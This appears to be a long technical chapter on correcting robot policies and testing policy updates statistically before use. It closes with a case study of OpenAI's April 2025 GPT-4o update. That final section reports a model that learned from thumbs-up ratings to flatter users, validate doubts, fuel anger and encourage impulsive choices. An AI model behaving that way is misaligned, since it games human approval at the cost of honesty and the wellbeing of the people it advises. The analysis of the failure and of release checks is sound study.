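### CorrectVLA turns one sentence into an adjustment

Someone who can't operate a robot may still be able to say what it did wrong. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) presents CorrectVLA, which needs one written sentence per task and no training. A person watches a failed attempt and writes, for example, that the arm should move "down, more, 0.0–0.5 s". A language model translates this into a direction, a size and a time window. The program adds that movement to the frozen policy's actions during the window, and the policy completes the rest of the task.

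The language model picks the size of the adjustment from a fixed range for each word. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. The adjustment grows from zero to this size and fades back to zero within the window.

This can fix a movement that is too short or too weak, but it can't make the robot pick up a different bowl. Kwon and colleagues labelled the failures of two robot policies on 90 unfamiliar simulated tasks and found that only 22 to 23 per cent of the failing instructions involved the right target but the wrong amount of movement. Most of the others involved a misunderstood instruction or the wrong object.

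The researchers reran failed attempts in simulation, adding a correction where they had written one. This recovered 65 of the 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of the 328 on unfamiliar ones. On a real robot arm whose base they had moved, one correction per failing run raised success from 10 to 30 of 30 attempts in each of two tests with the original objects, and from 2 to 24 of 30 with a new object. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 of 30, as expected for tasks where the policy lost track of the plan.

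A correction that fixes some failures can also cause new ones. Kwon and colleagues applied the correction for putting a mug in a microwave to all 50 attempts. It recovered 5 of the 9 failures (a repair rate of 56 per cent) but preserved only 33 of the 41 successes (a retention rate of 80 per cent), so total successes fell from 41 to 38. A user would do better to apply this correction only after a failure, if someone can put the mug back and let the robot try again.

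The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear how well other people would judge the size and timing of a correction. A vision-language model that watched the same failures and wrote the same kind of corrections fixed none of the failures, even with up to ten tries.

### A placebo test for a learned corrector

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a corrector's apparent success is due to chance. They used a frozen robot policy, π0.5, on four simulated tasks. When the arm stalled, a small network took over for 40 steps and then handed back control. This network had learned from rescues computed by a planning program with full access to the simulator, so no person supplied the corrections.

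For each starting scene, the policy ran without the corrector, then with it, and then without it again as a placebo. The study compared 3,888 pairs of attempts with and without the corrector.

| Task | Success without corrector | Change with corrector | Failures that succeeded on a plain re-run | Failures that succeeded with corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54.0% | +13.5 points | 43.2% | 63.5% |
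| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 points | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Place an object on the left | 38.3% | +2.3 points | 20.8% | 22.5% |
| Place an object on the right | 34.0% | −0.8 points | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Only the hammer task showed a gain distinguishable from chance. The corrector repaired 63.5 per cent of the failures there, but this greatly overstates its effect, because a placebo re-run of the unchanged policy succeeded on 43.2 per cent of them. The corrector kept 70.9 per cent of the successes, which seems poor, but the re-run kept only 63.2 per cent.

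CorrectVLA's simulation results have no such placebo, which Kwon and colleagues list as a limitation. If chance recoveries were common, some of the vision-language model's many tries should have succeeded by luck, so its failure is mildly reassuring. But its corrections may have ruined attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

Sheng and colleagues then replaced the learned corrector with a simple script that moves the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier. On the hammer task, the script raised success by 14.9 points with the same trigger and by 15.3 points with a timer. They found no reliable difference between the script and the corrector, though the data weren't precise enough to call them equivalent. Pausing the arm or making a fixed movement brought no detectable gain, so the retreat itself seems to help.

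They calculate that a system that could recognise a failed attempt, reset the scene and start again would gain about 19.9 points on this task, more than the corrector did. Resetting the objects is easy in a simulator but often difficult for a robot. All of these results come from one policy in simulation. A corrector that uses camera images might do better than this one, which reads only the arm's joint angles.

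A retreat can also do harm. In one test of placing an object on the left, it turned the policy's successes into failures at a rate 12.6 percentage points higher than a plain re-run did. On a real robot, moving the arm back at the wrong moment could cause a collision.

Sheng and colleagues therefore suggest testing each task before using a corrector on it. The share of failures the corrector rescues, divided by the share of successes it spoils, must exceed the policy's ratio of successes to failures. This condition follows from the same formula as Landeg and Tambe's. In the first 324 pairs on the hammer task, the first ratio was 1.84 and had to exceed 1.08. For the QR code it was 1.31 and had to exceed 1.72, so the corrector failed. With all 972 pairs, however, the QR code figures were 1.61 and 1.55, so the corrector passed. A few hundred pairs were enough to detect the large gain but not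 to determine whether a small one was real.

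## A statistical test that a changed policy must pass before it is used

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a test that keeps the risk of accepting a bad policy small when evidence is limited. Developers choose a minimum return, usually that of the baseline policy, and an acceptable probability of error, such as 5 per cent. In that case, the method proposes a new policy only if it can show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's return reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

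The test can be run before the candidate policy has taken any action, because it works from recorded episodes of the old policy. It uses only the recorded rewards and the probabilities with which the two policies choose each action, so it works the same way whether the change came from a person or an algorithm, such as retraining on residents' ratings or an automatic search.

### Keeping some of the records for the test

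Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. They use the training set to find one candidate policy and the test set to decide whether to accept it.

Developers split the episodes into training and test sets because a search favours candidates that look good, and some of them look good by luck. If developers test two candidates on the same data, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one can be as high as 10 per cent, and a search may compare thousands. Luck in the training episodes doesn't help a candidate on the test episodes.

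With few training episodes, the search tends to find policies that look excellent but then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the initial policy with a new one to form the candidate. In an equal blend, an action that the initial policy takes 40 per cent of the time has a probability between 20 and 70 per cent, whatever the new policy does. The program chooses the proportions by trying several on different parts of the training set.

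A candidate policy can also come from another source, such as a training session with a coach, and can go straight to the test as long as nobody used the test episodes to train it.

### Importance weighting on a trip with two decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from another policy's records. The program weights each recorded episode by how much more or less often the candidate would produce it than the old policy, because a plain average of the recorded returns would only give the old policy's return.

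Suppose the delivery robot makes two decisions on each trip. At the gate it takes the road or the courtyard, and near the door it uses the ramp or drives over the kerb. Under a policy π, the probability of a particular trip is

P(trip) = p(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the states in which the robot decides and a₁ and a₂ are its actions. The two p terms describe the world, for example how likely the robot is to find a van by the door. Nobody knows them exactly, but they are the same for both policies, so they cancel when the program divides the candidate's probability by the old policy's:

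w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_old(a₂|s₂)]

This ratio is the importance weight. Multiplying each recorded return R by its weight gives the right average:

Σ P_old(trip) × w × R = Σ P_new(trip) × R

The right-hand side is the return the candidate would earn on average.

For example, suppose the old policy chooses the road and the ramp 80 per cent of the time each, and the candidate chooses each 90 per cent of the time. A better choice then has a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and a worse choice has a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The returns in the table range from 0 to 1.

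| Trip | Share under old policy | Share under candidate | Weight | Return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, ramp | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.266 | 0.92 | 1.164 |
| Road, kerb | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.563 | 0.62 | 0.349 |
| Courtyard, ramp | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.563 | 0.62 | 0.349 |
| Courtyard, kerb | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.32 | 0.080 |

The old policy's average return is 0.80. The average of the last column, weighted by the old policy's proportions, is 0.86, which is also the average return the candidate would get if it made the trips itself.

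The old policy must sometimes take the actions that the candidate prefers. If it never took the road, the records would contain no road trips to weight, and the estimate would be too low. The method therefore doesn't work for a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, such as Kintsugi's written rules, unless someone adds a little randomness while collecting the data. The program also needs the probability of each recorded action.

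### Long episodes and large changes

The weights average 1, but some are much larger than others, which makes the estimate noisy. For a single decision in the example, the average squared weight is

0.8 × 1.125² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 1.0625.

The weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its decisions. With T decisions like these, the average squared weight is therefore 1.0625^T, and the variance is 1.0625^T − 1. A candidate that chose each option half the time would differ more from the old policy, with an average squared weight of 1.5625 per decision.

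| Decisions per trip | Variance of the weight, candidate at 90% | Variance of the weight, candidate at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.44 |
| 20 | 2.4 | about 7,500 |
| 100 | about 430 | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of episodes needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance. If every trip had the same return, the 90 per cent candidate would need about 3,300 times as many recorded trips when each trip has 100 decisions as when each has two. A robot arm that chooses 50 actions a second makes 3,000 decisions in a minute, so weighting whole episodes is impractical for most changes to its policy.

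Small, local changes are easier to evaluate. If the candidate differs from the old policy in only two of a trip's 100 decisions, the other 98 have a weight of 1, so the variance is the same as for a two-decision trip. For larger changes, developers can run the candidate in a simulator or on a spare robot. All the weights are then 1, and the rest of the test is unchanged.

### The same candidate with 100 and 400 episodes

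Suppose the developers know that the baseline's return is 0.80. In the test set, the candidate's weighted returns have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.40. With n episodes, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is approximately

0.86 − 1.645 × 0.40/√n.

With 100 episodes, the bound is 0.86 − 0.066 = 0.794, which is below 0.80, so the developers reject the candidate. With 400 episodes, the bound is 0.86 − 0.033 = 0.827, so they accept it. With the same estimated return, the bound would first pass 0.80 at 121 episodes.

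A rejection doesn't mean the candidate is worse. If its true return is 0.86, it has only about a 44 per cent chance of passing with 100 episodes, compared with 91 per cent with 400. Halving the improvement to 0.03 would roughly quadruple the number of episodes needed for the same chance of passing.

In practice the baseline's return is also an estimate. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, therefore compare the candidate's lower bound with an upper bound for the baseline, and split the permitted error equally between the two bounds. On 400 of the robot's trips, the candidate's lower bound would be 0.821 and the baseline's upper bound 0.817, so the candidate would only just pass.

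Estimating the difference between the policies directly is usually better. Each recorded trip then contributes (w − 1) × R, which is zero when both policies would have acted with the same probabilities. In the two-decision example, these contributions have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 100 trips, the lower bound on the mean is about 0.02. This is above zero, so a candidate that failed the first test would pass this one.

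The return also has to measure what the coach cares about. Under the robot's original reward, a candidate that does what the residents asked would have a lower return and fail the test. The developers could either recalculate the recorded rewards with the penalty for disturbing people before running the test, or set the minimum below the baseline's return, which the method allows, and check separately that the candidate does what the residents asked.

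### Mountain Car with three kinds of bound

The calculation above assumes that the average of the weighted returns roughly follows a normal distribution. But a few episodes can have very large weights, and most samples contain none of them. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound:

- A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It comes from a companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same researchers.
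- Student's t-test, which is almost the same as the calculation above, assumes a normal average.
- The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded values, with repetition, and examines how much their averages vary.

They first tried the bounds on artificial data with a similar long upper tail. A 95 per cent bound should be wrong 5 per cent of the time. The concentration inequality was so cautious that it was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The t-test was too cautious with small samples, but its error rate approached 5 per cent with larger ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

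Because of this caution, the concentration inequality needed more data than the other two tests on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task. With 50 recorded episodes, it never allowed a change. It needed 900 to produce an improvement, or 400 when the search limited candidates to blends with the initial policy. The t-test needed fewer episodes, and the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000 episodes, all three versions went directly to an optimal policy.

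Thomas and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly, using the best accepted policy so far to collect the next episodes. After 200 episodes, the t-test and bootstrap versions reached average returns between 0.70 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 when they used all 200 episodes for a single update. Repeated updates help because episodes from a better policy are more informative about even better policies.

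The test accepted a policy worse than the baseline in fewer than 0.6 per cent of the Mountain Car trials, well below the 5 per cent limit. It made no such errors in the two other tasks, a small grid world and a simulation of targeted advertising built on a company's real data. These low rates are reassuring, but a test has few chances to make this error when there is a lot of room for improvement. The error is harder to avoid when the baseline is already the best policy available.

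### Testing many candidates

*CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. In one simulation, the treatment was slightly harmful on average at every score, so the baseline of treating nobody was the best policy. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a policy worse than the baseline more than 80 per cent of the time. Every method with a proper test kept its error rate below the chosen limit.

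Developers who keep changing a policy also run a growing risk of accepting a worse one. If they run a 5 per cent test on each of 20 independent candidates that are all very slightly worse than the baseline, the chance of accepting at least one is about 64 per cent. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* stated that, with an error limit of δ per round, the total risk over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ, which is 50 per cent for ten rounds at 5 per cent.

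The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. For the robot's candidate with 400 test episodes, the lower bound falls from 0.827 to 0.808 if 10 candidates are tested, and to 0.798 if 50 are tested. With 50, the candidate would fail even though its own data haven't changed.

Bonferroni is too strict when the candidates are similar. Cutoffs at ages 30 and 31 assign almost the same people to treatment, so their estimates tend to be wrong together, and testing both adds little risk of a false positive. CSPI-MT measures these correlations and uses them to simulate how large the errors are likely to be across all the estimates. It then sets lower bounds just low enough to hold for all the selected candidates at once. It uses a fifth of the data to choose the cutoffs and the rest to test them.

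At a 5 per cent error limit, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as a t-test version of the 2015 method in two simulations, and about 50 per cent more often on data from a French experiment with job-search counselling. Testing several cutoffs explains only part of this, because a version that tested one cutoff also more than doubled the older method's success rate in both simulations. Like CSPI-MT, that version makes more precise estimates by using a model of the outcomes as well as weights. Testing several cutoffs helps most when the data are noisy and the best cutoff is hard to identify in advance.

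These policies make a single decision per person. A robot's developers could use the same idea to test several candidates, but they would still have to deal with the large weights that long episodes produce.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the candidate itself more cautious. The method finds several policies that perform almost equally well and keeps the baseline's action in some of the cases where they disagree. It varies how readily it does this to produce five candidates, from bold to cautious, and tests each with a fifth of the permitted error. In simulations of one-step decisions, the rate of wrong acceptances stayed at or below 5 per cent. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than the 2015 method, but with 500 or fewer, testing the single policy that looked best worked better.

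### When the past is a poor guide

All of these calculations assume that conditions will stay as they were when the robot made its recorded trips. If the records date from winter, when nobody sits in the courtyard, they will make the courtyard look harmless.

Chandak and colleagues measured the effect in a simulated recommendation system in which the user's interests gradually changed. They compared SPIN, their own method, with a test that ignores such changes. Both had a 5 per cent limit on the chance of adopting a policy that would do worse than the existing one.

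| Speed of change | Worse policies adopted: ordinary test | Worse policies adopted: SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The ordinary test performed worst under slow change, because the estimates go out of date while the bounds stay narrow. Under fast change, the returns vary so much that the bounds become wide and the test rejects most candidates.

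SPIN uses importance weights to estimate how the candidate would have performed in each past episode, then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast future performance. To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the sign of each past episode's deviation from the curve, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. SPIN's error rate was slightly above the limit at the two higher speeds of change. When nothing was changing, the extra caution reduced the average improvement from 0.85 to 0.62.

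This kind of forecast can track a gradual change, like the courtyard filling up as spring arrives, but it can't predict that someone will put up scaffolding overnight. Chandak and colleagues exclude sudden changes such as damage to a robot or new sensors. After a change like that, the developers would have to collect new records before trusting the test.

### Why 300 trips without a collision prove little

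A policy with a high average return can still cause rare harm. Suppose the baseline earns 0.80 and never hits anyone. The candidate earns 0.87 on 99 trips in 100, but on the other it hits someone and earns zero. Its average is still higher, at 0.86, so collecting more episodes makes it more likely to pass the test.

The obvious response is to count collisions separately. If the candidate makes 300 independent trips without one, the developers can find the highest collision rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence:

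(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A policy that hits someone on one trip in 100 would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 trips safely. In general, n trips without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that collisions happen on fewer than one trip in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trips without any. If one collision occurs, the developers need 473 trips instead of about 300 to keep the bound at 1 per cent.

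A small sample of test scenarios can miss regressions. Guan and Li's edited driving model had 13 regressions in 1,464 scenarios, and a test on a random 300 of those scenarios would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

Old records are even weaker evidence about rare failures. A baseline that keeps well away from the benches produces few records of what happens near them, and importance weighting can't add collisions that were never recorded. The trips must also resemble those the robot will make in use, since 300 trips in dry weather provide little evidence of how it will perform on ice.

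A separate limit at least prevents a high return from compensating for collisions. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) gives each safety requirement its own cost and threshold. In its example, a cart has to carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay within its track. The cost is 1 when a requirement is broken and 0 otherwise, so users only have to recognise a violation, not decide how many points it is worth.

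The expected cost is close to the probability of failure, but it discounts later violations. At a discount factor of 0.99, a collision after 100 steps counts as 0.37 of a collision. Developers who want to limit the probability of a collision would need to leave out the discount.

Adding requirements doesn't increase the risk of wrongly accepting a policy, whereas adding candidates does. A policy that collides too often must still pass the collision test, so its chance of being accepted is at most that test's error rate, however many other tests there are. However, each added test is another one that a good policy might fail. The protected tests in Kintsugi work similarly, but they check a list of specific behaviours instead of a bound on a rate.

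### A driving planner that tests its own updates

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) builds the test into the training of a simulated car. In each round, the current policy makes 39 drives. A candidate policy is trained on 13 of them with PPO, the standard algorithm from earlier comparisons, and the other 26 are used to calculate a bootstrap bound on the candidate's return at 90 per cent confidence. If the bound is above the current policy's estimated return, the candidate replaces it. Otherwise the current policy makes more drives.

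The experiments covered two emergencies. In one, a truck 15 metres ahead suddenly cuts in from the next lane, and in the other, a vehicle 10 metres ahead brakes hard. When updates had to pass the test, the return rose fairly steadily, while ordinary PPO's fluctuated. The final returns were 44.7 and 108.2 per cent higher than PPO's. With confidence levels of 70 or 80 per cent, the program accepted more updates but improved less steadily.

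The total return masked early losses in comfort and risk. Both scores fell at first because the car drove aggressively to gain speed, and they recovered only later. The final policy still had worse comfort and risk scores than a conventional rule-based planner, although it avoided many more collisions in the emergencies. The test had no separate limits for comfort or risk, so it could accept these losses.

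The final policy had no collisions in 100 test episodes of each emergency. This result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 per cent, by the calculation above.

Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, meaning that every new policy is better than the last, but the test doesn't guarantee this. If each of ten tests independently had the full 10 per cent chance of accepting a worse policy, the chance of at least one mistake would be 65 per cent. The comparison also ignores the uncertainty in the current policy's return.

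The scale of the returns causes a less visible problem. Thomas and colleagues scale them from 0 to 1, so a kind of episode missing from the records contributes 0, the worst possible value, and the estimate tends to be too low. Hu and colleagues scale them from −1 to 1. If the candidate would cause a crash that the records don't contain, it contributes 0 instead of a value near −1, and the estimate can be too high.

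On a simulated three-lane motorway with heavy traffic, the researchers used the rule-based planner as a fallback whenever it had the higher return. Compared with PPO with the same fallback, the tested policy achieved a 64.4 per cent higher return, drove 19.2 per cent faster on average and changed lanes about 46 per cent more often. All the results come from simulation, and the published algorithm's step count understates the driving needed because it leaves out the two thirds reserved for tests.

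### When a repaired policy only looks like its model

When developers have a trusted policy to imitate, judging a repair by how closely its behaviour resembles that policy's can be misleading, as an audit from July 2026 shows. *When Aggregate Alignment Misleads* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) used a simulated hotel whose policy sets room prices according to the time, the number of rooms left and the state of the market. The trusted policy was a fixed set of pricing rules, which was good but not necessarily the best possible.

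A language model repaired a simple starting policy using only summaries of how that policy's prices differed from the reference's in 12 types of situation, such as a tendency to charge too little in one of them. It did not see the reference's individual decisions or any revenue figures. A conventional tree search received the same information and could make the same kinds of edit. A third method converted the summaries directly into prices.

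Zhu and Chang then ran each final policy on 5,000 new episodes. They measured the difference in behaviour by adding up the differences in how often the policies used each price. The total is 0 if the proportions are identical and 2 if the policies have no prices in common.

| Policy | Revenue per available room | Difference over all episodes together | Average difference within an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
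| Starting policy | 102.8 | 1.153 | 1.153 |
| Reference | 108.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct conversion | 107.9 | 0.485 | 0.685 |
| Tree search | 98.9 | 0.214 | 0.766 |
| Language model | 108.5 | 0.266 | 0.609 |

The tree search came closest to the reference's overall mix of prices but earned less than the policy it was meant to repair. A policy can match the overall mix while using the prices in the wrong situations. For example, a hotel that charges high prices on quiet nights and low prices on busy ones can use each price exactly as often as a hotel that does the opposite.

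That can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhu and Chang also compared the policies in the situations that the reference encountered, separately for each of the 12 types. The tree search again came much closer to the reference (0.328, against 1.197 for the language model). Matching the reference in those situations didn't ensure good results once the policy's own prices determined which situations came next.

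In another experiment, the researchers gave the language model summaries with the situations mixed up. The resulting policy had an overall difference of 0.294, almost as small as before, but revenue fell to 94.3. Two more search methods, given about as many attempts as the language model, reduced the overall difference below 0.1 and earned revenue of 93.9 and 99.7.

A test of return would have correctly separated the main repairs. The 95 per cent interval for the language model's revenue is 107.6 to 109.3, well above the starting policy's 102.8, whereas the tree search's average is below 102.8. The test would also have been fair, because Zhu and Chang chose each policy before using the 5,000 episodes.

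The direct conversion earned nearly as much as the language model, but its prices within an episode were less like the reference's, which revenue alone would not have shown. Zhu and Chang point out that operators may want a policy to remain predictable and close to rules they have approved. A hotel that wants this would have to set a separate limit on the difference in behaviour, as the robot's developers would for collisions.

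## User ratings and the GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models used in its chatbot ChatGPT, partly on evidence that users liked the new version. The updated model flattered people and encouraged some of them in bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it four days after the release started. The human guidance came from ordinary users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had become part of the reward.

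### How a language model learns from preferences

A language model is a policy. Its state is the conversation so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. People can't rate every answer the model produces during training, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

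P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function from the COACH example. If people choose A 73 per cent of the time, the scores should differ by about 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model also learns the raters' weaknesses. Suppose that raters choose the friendlier of two equally accurate answers 60 per cent of the time. Friendliness then adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, to an answer's score. If the raters find a claim hard to check, they may also choose an accurate answer over an inaccurate one only 60 per cent of the time, in which case accuracy adds the same 0.4 points and a friendly wrong answer scores as high as a blunt correct one.

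A thumbs-up contains less information than a comparison, because the user rates one answer without seeing an alternative. The ratings also come only from people who choose to press the button. OpenAI hasn't explained how it converted the ratings into a reward. One simple way would be to train a network to predict the probability of a thumbs-up.

### What OpenAI changed, and what the model began to do

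OpenAI published two accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. The first gives few details, while the second describes how the company trains and tests its updates. Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a technical outage.

By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each update, developers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one candidate. They start with a model trained on a large amount of text and teach it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which cover, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the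 Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour, much as the style weights do for Sony's game agents. But ChatGPT's users couldn't set a weight back to zero, because the developers had fixed the weights before training and their effect was already in the model's parameters.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

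The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the pursuit of human approval, which can mean exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers instead of giving better ones. According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, GPT-4o validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The company was concerned about users' mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

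| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is not acceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The system prompt is the instructions that developers place before every conversation. Changing it alters the model's input, so OpenAI could do it within hours and reduce much of the harm. Restoring the old version replaced the model's parameters, which took longer but removed whatever the update had taught the model, including any improvements.

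### How a weak reward can reverse a ranking

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks ChatGPT about the plan. A candid answer explains the risk, while a flattering one praises the user's courage. The main reward is slightly higher for the candid answer, but immediate approval is much higher for the flattering one. The program multiplies approval by a small weight and adds it to the main reward.

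| Answer | Main reward | Immediate approval | Total with weight 0.1 | Total with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Flattering | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The ranking reverses when the new signal's weight exceeds 0.16. If the developers reduce the main signal's weight so that the two always add up to 1, the ranking reverses at just under 0.14. The totals in the last column differ by only 0.02, but reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely, so a small difference can produce a strong tendency to give that kind of answer.

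Changes that are harmless separately can also reverse the ranking when combined. The candid answer starts with a lead of 0.08. An approval signal with a weight of 0.1 reduces this lead by 0.05, and another training change might reduce it by 0.04. Developers who tested each change separately would have seen the candid answer stay ahead, but with both changes the flattering answer leads by 0.01.

### How much OpenAI knows about the cause

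OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial separately but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

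OpenAI was more definite in its first account, where it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this had made the model's answers overly supportive but disingenuous.

The update added the thumbs signal as a reward, and the released model was more sycophantic than the one before. The signal plausibly caused the sycophancy, but neither account reports an experiment that isolates its effect. OpenAI could have tested this by training another version with every change except the thumbs signal, as Luo and colleagues did when they removed takeovers from HIL-SERL's training. Comparing every combination of just three changes would require eight versions, and this update had more than three changes. OpenAI also hasn't published the weights of the signals or how often the old and new models flattered people, so outsiders can't estimate the size of the regression.

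### The checks before release

OpenAI describes several checks that a candidate model can go through. One is an A/B test, in which OpenAI gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it measures | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of questions | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
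| Expert testing | How the model seems to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers thought it felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and also answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not stated |
| Tests for severe risks, and attacks by testers | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and resistance to misuse | Not stated; OpenAI runs these for its most advanced models and risky new products |
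| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |
| Specific test for sycophancy | | None existed |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for misuse by people who wanted to do harm. A flattering model may also harm an ordinary user asking for advice. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track general progress than to block a launch.

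OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its expert testers didn't explicitly flag it. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, wasn't yet part of the release process. Some testers had a vague sense that something was wrong, and the company had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

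The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs ratings were both part of the reward and one of the measures in the test. Suppose the share of thumbs-up among ratings rises from 80 to 82 per cent, with 20,000 ratings for each version. The 95 per cent lower bound on the gain is about 1.4 percentage points, so the update would easily pass a statistical test. But the whole gain could come from flattery. Collecting more ratings would only make it more certain that people pressed the button more often. Testing on fresh users, like the separate test set that Thomas and colleagues use, reduces the risk of mistaking chance for improvement, but it doesn't correct for anything the ratings fail to measure.

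Users also often rate a response before they know how its advice turns out. Someone who is told that their restaurant plan is a wonderful idea may press thumbs-up within seconds and lose the money a year later. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Ratings may also change as people get used to a new style, since they tend to judge behaviour against what came before.

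### What a test for flattery could look like

A test for flattery could use the same two rates as the delivery robot's test. The developers could write, for example, 500 questions in which the user states a mistaken belief or a dangerous plan, and count how often each version clearly disagrees.

| | New version disagrees | New version agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version agreed | 10 | 40 | 50 |
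| Old version disagreed | 390 | 60 | 450 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The repair rate is 20 per cent and the retention rate about 87 per cent. The 60 regressions would be clear evidence of a problem, even if the new version had a higher approval rating. The developers should also compare the old version with itself to allow for chance, as in the placebo test of the robot corrector.

A test for sycophancy would need questions in which the user is right as well as questions in which the user is wrong, because a model that contradicted everyone would get full marks if the user were always wrong. It would also need someone to judge the answers. If the judges, like users, prefer agreeable answers, they may accept a weak objection accompanied by praise.

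### What OpenAI said it would change

In its first account, OpenAI promised to discourage sycophancy through changes to its training and system prompts, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let more people test models before release. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities and adjust the model's behaviour with real-time feedback. These controls would be closer to Sony's style settings, and one user's taste for praise would no longer have to affect the default for everyone.

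The second account concentrates on the release process. OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users and better offline and A/B tests. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, which it hadn't done in April.

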